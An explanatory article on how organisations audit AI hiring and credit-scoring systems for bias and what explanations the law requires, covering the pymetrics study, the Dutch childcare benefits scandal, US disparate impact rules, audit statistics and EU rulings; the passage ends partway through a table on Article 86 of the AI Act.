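# Bias audits and explainability standards for AI decisions in organisations

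## How organisations use AI to decide about people

Employers, banks, insurers and public bodies use artificial intelligence to score, rank and reject people. A typical system computes a number from data about an applicant, and the organisation uses that number to decide whom to interview, whom to lend to or whose benefit claim to investigate. Such systems may treat some groups of people worse than others without good reason, and the people affected often cannot find out why a decision went against them. A bias audit is a structured check, with a recorded result, of whether a decision system treats groups of people unfairly. Explainability standards set out what an organisation must be able to say about how its system reached an output.

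### One job application, from data to decision

Hiring is the easiest place to see how these decisions are made, because researchers have had access to one vendor's records. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that passed through pymetrics, which sold screening software to large employers. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers and date from December 2018 to December 2022, before most employers had tools built on large language models. Newer products follow much the same sequence of steps.

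When someone applies for an analyst's job at one of these employers, the employer sends her to the pymetrics platform to play 12 or 16 short online games. Software turns her play into data meant to capture traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed, trust and planning ability. pymetrics keeps the results for 330 days and reuses them if she applies to another of its clients in that time.

Before scoring the applicant, pymetrics had already built the model using game data from at least 50 people who held the job at that employer and from random people in its own database. It trained a classifier (a program that sorts cases into two classes) to tell the two groups apart. The employer's main influence was its choice of which employees to use as examples. The applicant's score, a number between 0 and 1, is roughly an estimate of how likely her game data is to belong with the employees'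 data.

A cut-off of 0.5 then turns the score into a label. Applications above it get "recommend" and those below it get "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications fell below the cut-off. Some clients preferred three colour-coded bands or five tiers.

Finally, the recruiter sees the label and decides whom to interview. Bommasani and colleagues count "do not recommend" as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, far more than anyone would read. This is an assumption, since the study uses scores and recommendations and does not follow applicants to an interview or a job. It seems fair at that volume but would be less safe for a small employer. Earlier research they cite found that, with fewer applications, people whom the software had ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

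Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, pymetrics is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. The applicant has no say in who supplies the system or how it is designed. In lending, one organisation often fills both roles. The European Central Bank held workshops on AI with 13 large banks, and its *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that most of those with AI credit scoring had built the models themselves. Recruitment and credit scoring are both high-risk uses under the Act, so they fall under its strictest duties short of a ban.

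### Where bias can enter

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as sex, race, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of such a trait, such as rejecting applicants because they are women. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. For example, a rule against career breaks of more than a year will exclude more women than men, so the employer would have to justify it. A gap between groups is therefore not unlawful in itself, but the organisation may have to justify the rule that produced it. The similar but not identical American concepts are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

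Bias can enter through the training examples, which are the current analysts, hired in earlier rounds. If managers in those rounds favoured men, most of the examples will be men, and a model trained to pick out similar people can repeat that preference even though nobody wrote it down. The pymetrics method has a further weakness, because people who have the job are not necessarily good at it. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict performance. Lending models can also reproduce past discrimination. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a credit model that maximises overall profit while rejecting creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data contain the results of redlining, the old practice of refusing loans in minority neighbourhoods.

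Small samples cause a different problem. If a group makes up 6% of a workforce, 50 examples will include about three of its members, and how those three happen to play the games will represent the whole group. Auditors also lack data on small groups. Ferrara shows that the usual measures of unfairness vary so much in small groups that auditors raise false alarms, while a fixed threshold can lead them to miss real gaps in large groups. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had not stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for gaps affecting Black applicants.

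Deleting race and sex from the data, an approach researchers call "fairness through unawareness", does not prevent bias, because other inputs can act as proxies that carry much of the same information (Ferrara). A postcode can stand in for ethnicity, and a gap in a CV for motherhood. Bommasani and colleagues found group differences even in the pymetrics system, which used game results with no names or addresses, and whose maker tried to remove such differences from each model. In 10.6% of the positions they could test, the system recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most-recommended group, a gap that US regulators treat as a warning sign and that was unlikely to be due to chance. For Asian applicants the figure was 5.3%. The study does not establish whether particular games or employers' choice of examples caused these gaps, or whether any employer could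 have justified them.

The choice of cut-off score can by itself create or hide a gap between groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. At a cut-off of 0.5, 60 men and 54 women pass, so the women's pass rate is 90% of the men's. With the same model and scores but a cut-off of 0.8, 20 men and 12 women pass, and the women's rate is only 60% of the men's. An employer that interviews only the top scorers has in effect raised the cut-off, and a check at 0.5 will not show the gap at that higher level.

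The recruiter may follow the label every time, or overrule it more readily for some candidates than for others. Organisations often cite this human step as a safeguard, but how much protection it gives varies a great deal. Most of the banks in the ECB's workshops said that AI supported a human decision on credit, except for small retail loans, which they often automated. But they differed widely on what a "human in the loop" meant, and at some banks it meant only that a member of staff would explain the decision if the customer asked.

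Mistakes made at any of these steps can also recur across a person's applications, because many employers buy from the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions got a "do not recommend" for all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough with independent decisions. The same team also analysed an earlier experiment, in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, and found that the pattern of rejections was consistent with independent decisions. The two datasets cover different kinds of job and different countries, so the comparison is only suggestive.

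### What an audit examines, and what can be explained

Bias can come from the data, the cut-off or the recruiter, so it matters what an auditor examines. To audit a model, an auditor feeds it inputs and compares its outputs. An audit of a decision process covers everything between application and outcome, including who applied, where the employer set the cut-off and what recruiters did with the labels. To audit an organisation, an auditor checks who is responsible for the system, what records they keep, and whether anyone acts when a test reveals a problem.

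Checking how a hiring tool was trained and checking its results in live use can give different answers about the same product. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company constrained them during training to avoid large gaps between groups. Bommasani and colleagues then found such gaps in live use. When they pooled all the vendor's recommendations, no racial group fell below the four-fifths line, but gaps appeared when they analysed each position separately. Their summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives the hypothetical example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out when averaged.

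Transparency, interpretability and explanation are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Transparency concerns what an organisation discloses, such as the fact that it uses a screening system or what data go into it. Interpretability is whether a person can follow the model's calculation from inputs to score. An explanation is what a particular person is told about a particular decision. An organisation can have any of these without the others. A bank could score customers with a ten-line points table that any clerk can follow, but keep the table secret. It could also use a model that nobody can follow and still send each rejected customer a letter with reasons, which would raise the question of where those reasons came from.

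Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that the 13 banks taking part in workshops mainly used models based on decision trees for credit scoring. A person can follow one small tree of yes-or-no questions, but these models often add up the results of several hundred trees, which a person can hardly follow. Most of the banks told the ECB that they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions. Some could name the factors behind an output but could not describe the decision process, and the banks had no common understanding of what "explainability" means.

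### How common these systems are

Published estimates of how many employers use AI or algorithms in hiring range from about a quarter to over 90%. SHRM, the US association of human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025. Of these, 39% said their organisation used AI in HR, and 27% said it used AI in recruiting. Much of that use was routine, such as scheduling interviews or extracting data from CVs. Bommasani and colleagues, citing an earlier source, state that over 90% of US employers rely on algorithms to screen or rank applicants. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap, since simple filtering software can count as a hiring algorithm but many HR staff would not call it AI.

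Surveys by companies that sell CV-writing tools fall in between, and they also disagree with each other. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a 2026 survey in which 79% of 1,000 US hiring managers said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring, but only 35% said they used it to screen or rank applications. O'Bannon's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* reports another, in which 65% of hiring managers said that AI rejects applicants before any human review. It is hard to see how both could be right, and SHRM's survey is the better guide to how many employers use AI. But it may understate how many applicants encounter AI, because large employers receive more applications, and 60% of the largest organisations in the sample used AI in HR, compared with 33% of small ones.

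Estimates of AI use among lenders also depend on what is being measured. The European Banking Authority's *Nearly all EU banks use AI, tokenisation is gaining momentum* (2026) reports that 99% of European banks use AI for some purpose. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which surveyed 352 financial firms worldwide, 54% were at least piloting AI for modelling credit risk. The ECB's figures imply that far fewer banks actually use AI for credit scoring, about one in seven of the roughly 110 that report to it. Ten of its workshop banks did so, and they made up about 67% of the large banks that reported such systems in operation, which implies a total of about 15. Fully automatic decisions are rarer than AI assistance in general. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* describes a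 mid-2026 survey, sponsored by two software vendors, in which 10% of 300 bank executives said AI already made autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The best-known case of harm comes from the Dutch tax administration, which pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which claims its staff should check by hand, and one of the model's inputs was whether the claimant held Dutch citizenship. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, officials who received a high-risk file got no information about why the model had selected it. If the official then found a mistake, even a missing signature, the administration could demand the whole benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros.

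Dutch officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and many fell deep into debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. That December the country's data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory handling of nationality data. The model was only part of the problem. It steered officials towards some families' files more than others', on grounds that neither the families nor the officials could see. Officials also singled out people by nationality without using the model, and for years the courts upheld the rule that a small mistake could cost a family everything it had received.

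There are four main views on how to hold organisations to account for such systems. The first is that auditors should measure outcomes by comparing how often the system selects or rejects people from each group. The second is that an organisation owes each person it decides about reasons they can understand and contest. The third, on which the EU AI Act largely rests, is that organisations should document how they build, test and supervise their systems, so that they can show an authority how they control bias. The fourth is that no organisation can be relied on to examine itself, so independent researchers, journalists and regulators need access to audit its systems.

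## The view that an audit should measure outcomes for each group

Supporters of measuring outcomes argue that discrimination shows in results, which anyone with the records can count. If a screening tool passes half of the men who apply and a third of the women, an auditor can establish that without reading the model's code or knowing what its designers intended. US employment regulators worked this way from 1978, and many auditors and civil rights groups still do.

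People who hold this view think an audit should measure outcomes for each group rather than look for intent. A model has no motives, and its vendor and the employer may both have wanted a fair tool. If the law covered only deliberate discrimination, an applicant wrongly screened out by such a tool would have no claim against anyone. Inspecting the model is often hard too, because vendors guard their models as trade secrets and even the builder may be unable to follow the calculation. Outcomes can be counted in the same way whether a points table, a language model or a human manager made the decisions, so an employer can check whether new software treats groups better or worse than the people who used to do the screening.

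Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, applies this reasoning to AI. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US workplace discrimination law. She argues that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 sets one test for any screening device, whether it measures what the job requires, and that a machine scoring résumés should have to meet it too. She worries that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. The results may then be the only evidence an investigator has.

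Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that, in European law, a gap between groups may be enough to make the organisation prove that it has not discriminated. The EU definition of indirect discrimination also covers a disadvantage that a rule would cause, so an auditor can test for it before the tool has rejected anyone.

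### The American law and the 2026 challenge to it

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act is the main US statute on disparate impact at work. In August 1978 four federal agencies, including the EEOC and the Justice Department, adopted common rules for applying it to hiring tests, the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under these rules, a procedure with an adverse impact on a group counts as discrimination unless the employer justifies it. *The Uniform Guidelines on Employment Selection Procedures*, from SIOP, the professional society of industrial psychologists, notes that people who sue over tests under the Guidelines rely on statistics and do not allege intent.

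*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes how a disparate impact case has traditionally worked. The person suing must show a significant gap between groups and the specific practice that caused it. The employer must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

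In June 2026 the Justice Department told the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact violate the Constitution. The department's lawyers argued that holding employers liable for unequal results, whatever their intent, pressures them to discriminate by race to even out the numbers. They would limit liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the enforcement agencies replied that the Supreme Court has long found claims based on unequal results compatible with claims of intentional discrimination. They added that the department's opinion relies heavily on a concurrence that Justice Scalia wrote alone. The department's worry has some force where an employer treats a ratio as a pass mark and adjusts its selections to reach it, but less under the full legal procedure, which lets an employer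 keep a test with unequal results by showing that the job requires it.

The EEOC acted on the June opinion on 8 December 2026, when it voted 2–1 to rescind the Guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, as TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports. The statute has not changed. The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims survive it. An employer that stops measuring outcomes for each group can therefore still be sued over differences in those outcomes.

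On the same day, the EEOC ended a rule dating from 1966 under which large companies had to send it yearly figures on their staff by race, ethnicity and sex. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) quotes the dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal: "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." The chair, Andrea Lucas, says the agency can still subpoena such data in an investigation. The reports covered only employees, so an auditor with an employer's own applicant records can work without them.

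### How an auditor measures a gap

The auditor first settles which decision to examine and for which job. "Selected" could mean that the software recommended someone, that a recruiter interviewed them or that the employer hired them, and each may give a different result. Results can also vary by job. In the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues found that, on average, the software recommended Black applicants for sales jobs at 94% of the rate for the most-recommended group. For architecture and engineering jobs the figure was 65%, although it rests on only eight positions.

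Next the auditor needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. Employers usually ask applicants, who may decline to answer. With that information the auditor can calculate two figures for each group:

selection rate = people selected ÷ people who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 600 from group A and 400 from group B.

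| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Selected | 300 | 164 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 41% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The four-fifths rule sets a threshold impact ratio of 0.8. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies will "generally" regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact and will generally not regard a higher one that way. This tool passes, but five fewer selections from group B would have put its ratio below 0.8.

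The auditor then tests whether a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The usual method is a two-sample z-test, which divides the gap by the amount of random variation to expect if the tool treated both groups alike:

z = (a − b) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/n)]

Here a and b are the two selection rates, m and n are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for everyone together. In the example, p is 464 out of 1,000, or 0.464. The gap is 0.09 and the denominator is about 0.032, so z is about 2.8. By convention, a z above 1.96 is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction less than one time in 20. It would produce a gap as large as the one in the example about one time in 200.

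So the tool passes the four-fifths rule, although the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Under the rule, a smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". One way to judge practical significance is to count the people affected. If the tool had selected group B at group A's rate, 36 more of its members would have gone through. Bommasani and colleagues used a stricter definition, counting a position only if it had both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant gap, and this tool would not meet it. The EEOC called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", and an auditor who reports only a pass or fail against it leaves out whether the gap is statistically significant and how many people it affects.

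The two tests disagree most when the number of applicants is very small or very large. If a tool selects 10 of 20 applicants from one group and 3 of 10 from another, the impact ratio is 0.6, which looks serious. However, z is only about 1.0, and selecting one more person from the second group would have raised the ratio to 0.8. The regulations therefore make an exception for gaps that are based on small numbers and are not significant. With 60,000 applicants in one group and 40,000 in the other, selection rates of 50% and 49% give a z of about 3.1, though few people would see that gap as a serious barrier.

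When an auditor runs many tests, some gaps will look significant by chance. Bommasani and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 30 applicants in a position and then applied a standard correction for the number of tests. The correction reduced the share of positions showing adverse impact from 17.6% to 10.6% for Black applicants and from 6.1% to 0.8% for Hispanic applicants. Without it, most of the adverse impact reported against Hispanic applicants could not have been distinguished from chance.

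### From a gap to a remedy

Once a gap looks real, the auditor looks for its cause. The auditor compares selection rates at each stage to see whether the gap first appears in the scores, at the cut-off or when recruiters choose among the people the tool recommended. If it first appears in the scores, the auditor can remove or change one input at a time and see how far the gap shrinks. If a timed puzzle accounts for most of the gap, for example, the employer would have to show that speed at puzzles has something to do with the job.

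Even if it has, there may be a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another way of selecting people that serves the employer's purpose about as well and disadvantages the group less. Many models can predict an outcome about equally well while choosing different people, so the first one a vendor builds is unlikely to be the fairest available. To search for an alternative, the vendor trains versions with different inputs, training examples or cut-offs, then compares how well each predicts performance and what its impact ratio is. If dropping the puzzle raises the ratio from 0.82 to 0.93 without making predictions less accurate, the employer has little reason to keep the puzzle.

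How much accuracy an employer must give up is harder to settle. According to Knappenberger, the Justice Department's June opinion would require anyone who sues to show that the alternative is equally effective. Employers could refuse more alternatives under that standard than under one that required only roughly equal effectiveness. To apply either standard, an employer needs a sound measure of performance, but many have only managers' ratings, which can carry the same bias as the tool.

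The last step is to test the new version on fresh applicants. A version chosen because it looked fair on last year's data may have looked fair partly by luck, and next year's applicants may differ from last year's.

### Scores without a cut-off, and combinations of groups

Some tools only score candidates and leave employers to decide how many to take forward, so there is no selected group to count. For these tools, New York City's Local Law 144, which has required yearly published bias audits of certain hiring tools since July 2023, uses the median score as the cutoff. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that the auditor works out what share of each group scored above the median for the whole sample, then divides each share by the highest one to get an impact ratio. The law sets no pass mark for that ratio, so an employer whose tool shows a large gap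 complies once it publishes the result.

Using the median as the cutoff makes scoring tools easy to compare, but employers rarely interview half of their applicants, so the published audit won't show a gap between groups that appears only among the top scorers.

Local Law 144 also requires figures for combinations of sex and race, such as Black women, because a gap can disappear when an auditor looks at each trait separately. For example, a tool might select 30 of 100 Black women, 50 of 100 Black men, 50 of 100 white women and 30 of 100 white men. The selection rate is then 40% for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants, so every comparison on a single trait gives a perfect ratio of 1. Yet the tool selects Black women at only 60% of the rate for Black men. Kearns and others, cited by Grazioso and colleagues, named this pattern "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing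 electoral districts to fix a result.

Checking every combination of characteristics soon becomes impossible. Two sexes, seven ethnic groups, five age bands and disability status already make 140 subgroups, most of which would have too few members at a typical employer to give a reliable rate. Kearns and colleagues weight each subgroup's gap by the subgroup's size, which reduces false alarms but gives the least weight to the smallest minorities. New York avoids most of the difficulty by requiring figures only for sex and race, which leaves out age, disability and pregnancy.

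### Comparing people in similar positions

Employers often explain a gap by saying that the groups differ in some qualification that matters for the job. The auditor can check this by comparing people who are alike in that respect. Suppose the tool in the example of 1,000 applicants favours people with a professional certificate.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected |
|---|---|---|
| With certificate | 270 of 450 (60%) | 126 of 210 (60%) |
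| Without certificate | 30 of 150 (20%) | 38 of 190 (20%) |
| All applicants | 300 of 600 (50%) | 164 of 400 (41%) |

The two groups do equally well among people with the certificate and among people without it. The whole gap arises because 75% of group A hold the certificate, compared with 52.5% of group B. If the job requires the certificate, the employer has a good justification for the gap.

But the arithmetic would be identical if the first row held people without a career break and the second row people with one. In that case, controlling for the factor would hide the rule that put women at a disadvantage. Grazioso and colleagues warn that controlling for a proxy can mask a gap this way. They point out that calling a factor legitimate is a value judgement, much like the legal question of whether a rule is justified. An auditor should therefore publish the gap both with and without controls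 and give the reason for each control.

Unlike selection rates, error rates take into account whether each person could do the job. The false negative rate is the share of capable people whom the tool rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people whom it selects. If 250 people in group A could do the job well and the tool rejects 50 of them, the group's false negative rate is 20%. If group B has 150 such people and the tool rejects 45, its rate is 30%, so the tool is more likely to reject a capable person from group B than one from group A.

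Precision is the share of selected people who turn out to be suitable. With the same figures, 200 of the 300 people selected from group A can do the job, a precision of 67%, compared with 105 of 164, or 64%, in group B. An employer may care most about precision, since it indicates whether recommended candidates from both groups are equally likely to be suitable. Rejected applicants have more reason to care about the false negative rate.

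All of these measures depend on information that organisations usually lack. An employer sees how well people perform only if it hires them, and a bank sees whether people repay only if it lends to them. Error rates in hiring and lending therefore rest on estimates of how rejected applicants would have done. Selection rates don't require such estimates, which is one reason regulators have relied on them.

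### Paired tests

A paired test gives a system two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership and compares the outputs. To test a CV screener, a researcher writes a realistic CV, makes a copy and changes only the name. The researcher repeats this with many CVs, using several names for each group because a single name may also suggest a person's age or social class. The researcher then compares the average scores and counts the pairs in which one version passes and the other fails. Signs other than names also work. Bommasani and colleagues cite experiments with racially distinctive names, such as Jamal, and with hobbies associated with one sex, such as softball.

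Human recruiters are harder to test than software, because a recruiter who receives two CVs that are identical except for the name will notice. Researchers instead send CVs that differ slightly and assign the names at random, so that the other differences even out over many applications. With software, the same model can score two CVs that differ only in the name.

The method isolates the effect of a sign of group membership, such as a name. If the score drops when only the name changes, qualifications cannot explain the drop. Researchers need no data on real applicants and no cooperation from the employer. The result also comes close to showing direct discrimination, so it would remain useful evidence even if US courts accepted the Justice Department's view that gaps in outcomes between groups are not enough on their own.

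Changing only the name on a CV can miss bias that comes from the rest of the CV. Suppose a screening tool marks down any CV with a two-year gap. It penalises such a CV equally whether the name is "Daniel" or "Maria", so the test finds no bias. Among real applicants, more women than men have such gaps, so the tool still rejects women more often. A system like pymetrics scores only game results, so there is no name to swap.

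### Auditing one decision at a time

Group figures do not identify which applicants lost out, so they give a reviewer with time to recheck a few hundred rejections no idea where to start. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes to fill this gap by running something like a paired test on every real applicant. The auditor sorts the inputs into merit factors, such as skills and experience, and protected traits together with their close proxies. For each applicant the method replaces the second set with the values of the most favoured group, leaves the merit factors alone and runs the model again:

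shift = original score − score after the replacement

A negative shift means that the applicant's protected traits or their proxies lowered the score. If the shift also moves the applicant across the cut-off, the method flags the decision for review and lists the inputs responsible. The cut-off matters because a five-point shift can decide the outcome for someone close to it but make no difference to someone far below it.

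Barach tested the method on two public datasets, neither of which involves real hiring decisions. One consists of US census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for a successful application, and the other comes from criminal risk assessment. On the census data, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest identified 55% of the people the model had harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers picked cases by group membership. However, this comparison favours the method because Barach defines a harmed person as someone whose rejection becomes an acceptance when the method makes its replacement. The result shows that the method finds such decisions efficiently, but not how many other unfair decisions it misses.

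It misses some, for the same reason an ordinary paired test does: any proxy that the auditor fails to list, or lists as merit, stays in the score. When Barach corrected the flagged decisions, the impact ratio rose substantially but still fell short of parity. The gap remained because the inputs treated as merit, which in the census data were education, weekly working hours and type of employer, also carried information about people's group.

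## The view that each person should be given reasons

Barach's method gives an organisation's reviewers a list of rejections worth rechecking, but the applicants on that list never see it. Consumer groups, many data protection lawyers and, increasingly, the European courts think applicants should be given the reasons for their rejection.

Supporters of this view argue that group figures can miss errors in individual cases. A lender can approve men and women at equal rates and still refuse one woman because a credit agency has confused her with someone of the same name. An impact ratio would not reveal that mistake, but she could spot it if she learned that the lender had counted a debt she never had. An applicant whose records are correct may want to know what to change before applying again, and one who thinks the decision was unlawful needs to know the grounds for it before she can challenge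 it.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) makes this argument in legal terms. BEUC, which represents more than 40 national consumer organisations, says people need an explanation before they can use their other rights. It quotes the law professor Margot Kaminski, who argues that people cannot use a right to correct data without seeing the errors, or a right against discrimination without seeing which factors counted. BEUC also expects that requiring companies to disclose their criteria will deter them from using ones they could not defend. This is plausible, but BEUC offers no evidence for it.

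### A useless refusal and a useful one

Suppose a bank's scoring system turns down an application for a €6,000 loan. The bank could send either of these invented letters.

| | Letter of little use | Letter the applicant can act on |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "We cannot offer you a loan at this time." | "We refused your loan because our scoring system gave you 540 points and we lend from 580." |
| Reasons | "Our automated assessment gives equal weight to many factors, and you did not meet our criteria." | "Two things lowered your score most: a missed phone payment of €45 in March, and only four months at your current address." |
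| What would have changed the result | (nothing) | "Without the missed payment you would have scored 595, and we would have approved the loan." |
| What to do next | "You are welcome to apply again in future." | "If the payment record is wrong, send us proof and we will score you again. You can also ask for a review by a member of staff who has the power to overturn the decision." |

The useful letter does not disclose the bank's formula or anything about other customers. Its sentence about the 595 points is a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the inputs that would have altered the decision. The bank can write that sentence truthfully only if it can work out which inputs mattered, and this is difficult with complex models.

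### When a score is itself a decision

The most relevant rights are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) lets her obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, as AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) recounts.

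Both rights apply only if an automated system took the decision, and in lending it can be unclear who took it. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) faced that problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA. SCHUFA is a German agency that sells lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from the agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

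The Court held that SCHUFA's scoring was itself an automated decision if lenders drew "strongly" on the score. Otherwise applicants would be left without an explanation, because the agency could say it had made no decision and the lender generally would lack the information to explain the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that binds organisations whether or not anyone invokes it.

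The ruling's reach is less certain. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of lending, in which a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court set no threshold for how strongly a lender must rely on a score. By the same reasoning, a vendor such as pymetrics would be making the decision if an employer interviewed only the people the vendor's software recommended. The argument is weaker if recruiters shortlist many people the software ranked low, as can happen when there are fewer applicants. Whether Article 22 applies to a product could therefore depend on how each employer uses it.

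Consumer credit raises similar borderline cases. According to MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025), an Austrian court has asked the CJEU whether an online shop makes an automated decision when it uses credit ratings to withhold options such as paying by instalments.

### What the organisation has to explain

The CJEU considered what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good, which could not explain the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet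 had not explained enough. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce that ruling, and CK went back to court.

This time the court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what CK needed. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the company's answer.

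The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and why it produced its result. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", briefly and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, but the organisation must still give an explanation when the calculation is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, as the useful letter does with the missed payment.

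An organisation also cannot refuse simply by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

The judgment covers only decisions that fall under Article 22, so it does not help an applicant whom a recruiter rejected after weighing a score with other factors. The CJEU also did not adopt the expert's list. The Vienna court had worried that companies could give false explanations if nobody could check them. The CJEU ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain why its two results differed, but it did not require the company to give CK the means to verify that explanation. An authority or court that receives the withheld material could verify the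 explanation for her.

In March 2026 the CJEU gave organisations another ground for refusing, according to Reed Smith's *Access denied*, by ruling that a company may reject even a person's first request for data if the request is abusive. The person in that case had sent the request 13 days after subscribing to the company's newsletter. The same judgment made it easier to claim compensation for breaches. Arthur Cox's *Brillen Rottler* reports that a proposed amendment to the GDPR would go further, letting organisations refuse if they reasonably believe that someone is using the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An organisation might then refuse a rejected applicant who wanted reasons for a discrimination claim. The EU's data protection authorities have suggested reconsidering the amendment's lighter burden of proof.

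The proposal would also rewrite Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the new wording would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop that change. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations with the other EU institutions come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing text of Article 22 applies until those negotiations finish.

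### Article 86 of the AI Act

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act gave people no right to an explanation. According to AlgoSoc, negotiators later added one in Article 86, with little discussion. The article's first paragraph, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers some decisions that the GDPR does not.

| Words of Article 86(1) | What they mean for an applicant |
|---|---|
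| "Any affected person" | Anyone subject to the decision may ask. The GDPR protects only people whose personal data the organisation uses. |
| "a decision which is taken by the deployer" | The applicant asks the employer or bank, not the software vendor. |
| "on the basis of the output" | A person may have taken the decision with the system's help. It need not be fully automatic. |
| "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III" | Annex III includes recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 86 leaves out the systems in point 2, which concerns critical infrastructure. |
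| "legal effects or similarly significantly affects" | Refusing someone a job or a loan would normally qualify. |
| "in a way that they consider to have an adverse impact" | The applicant must consider that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She does not seem to have to prove it first. |
| "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" | The organisation must explain what the system did, such as ranking applicants or filtering them out. |

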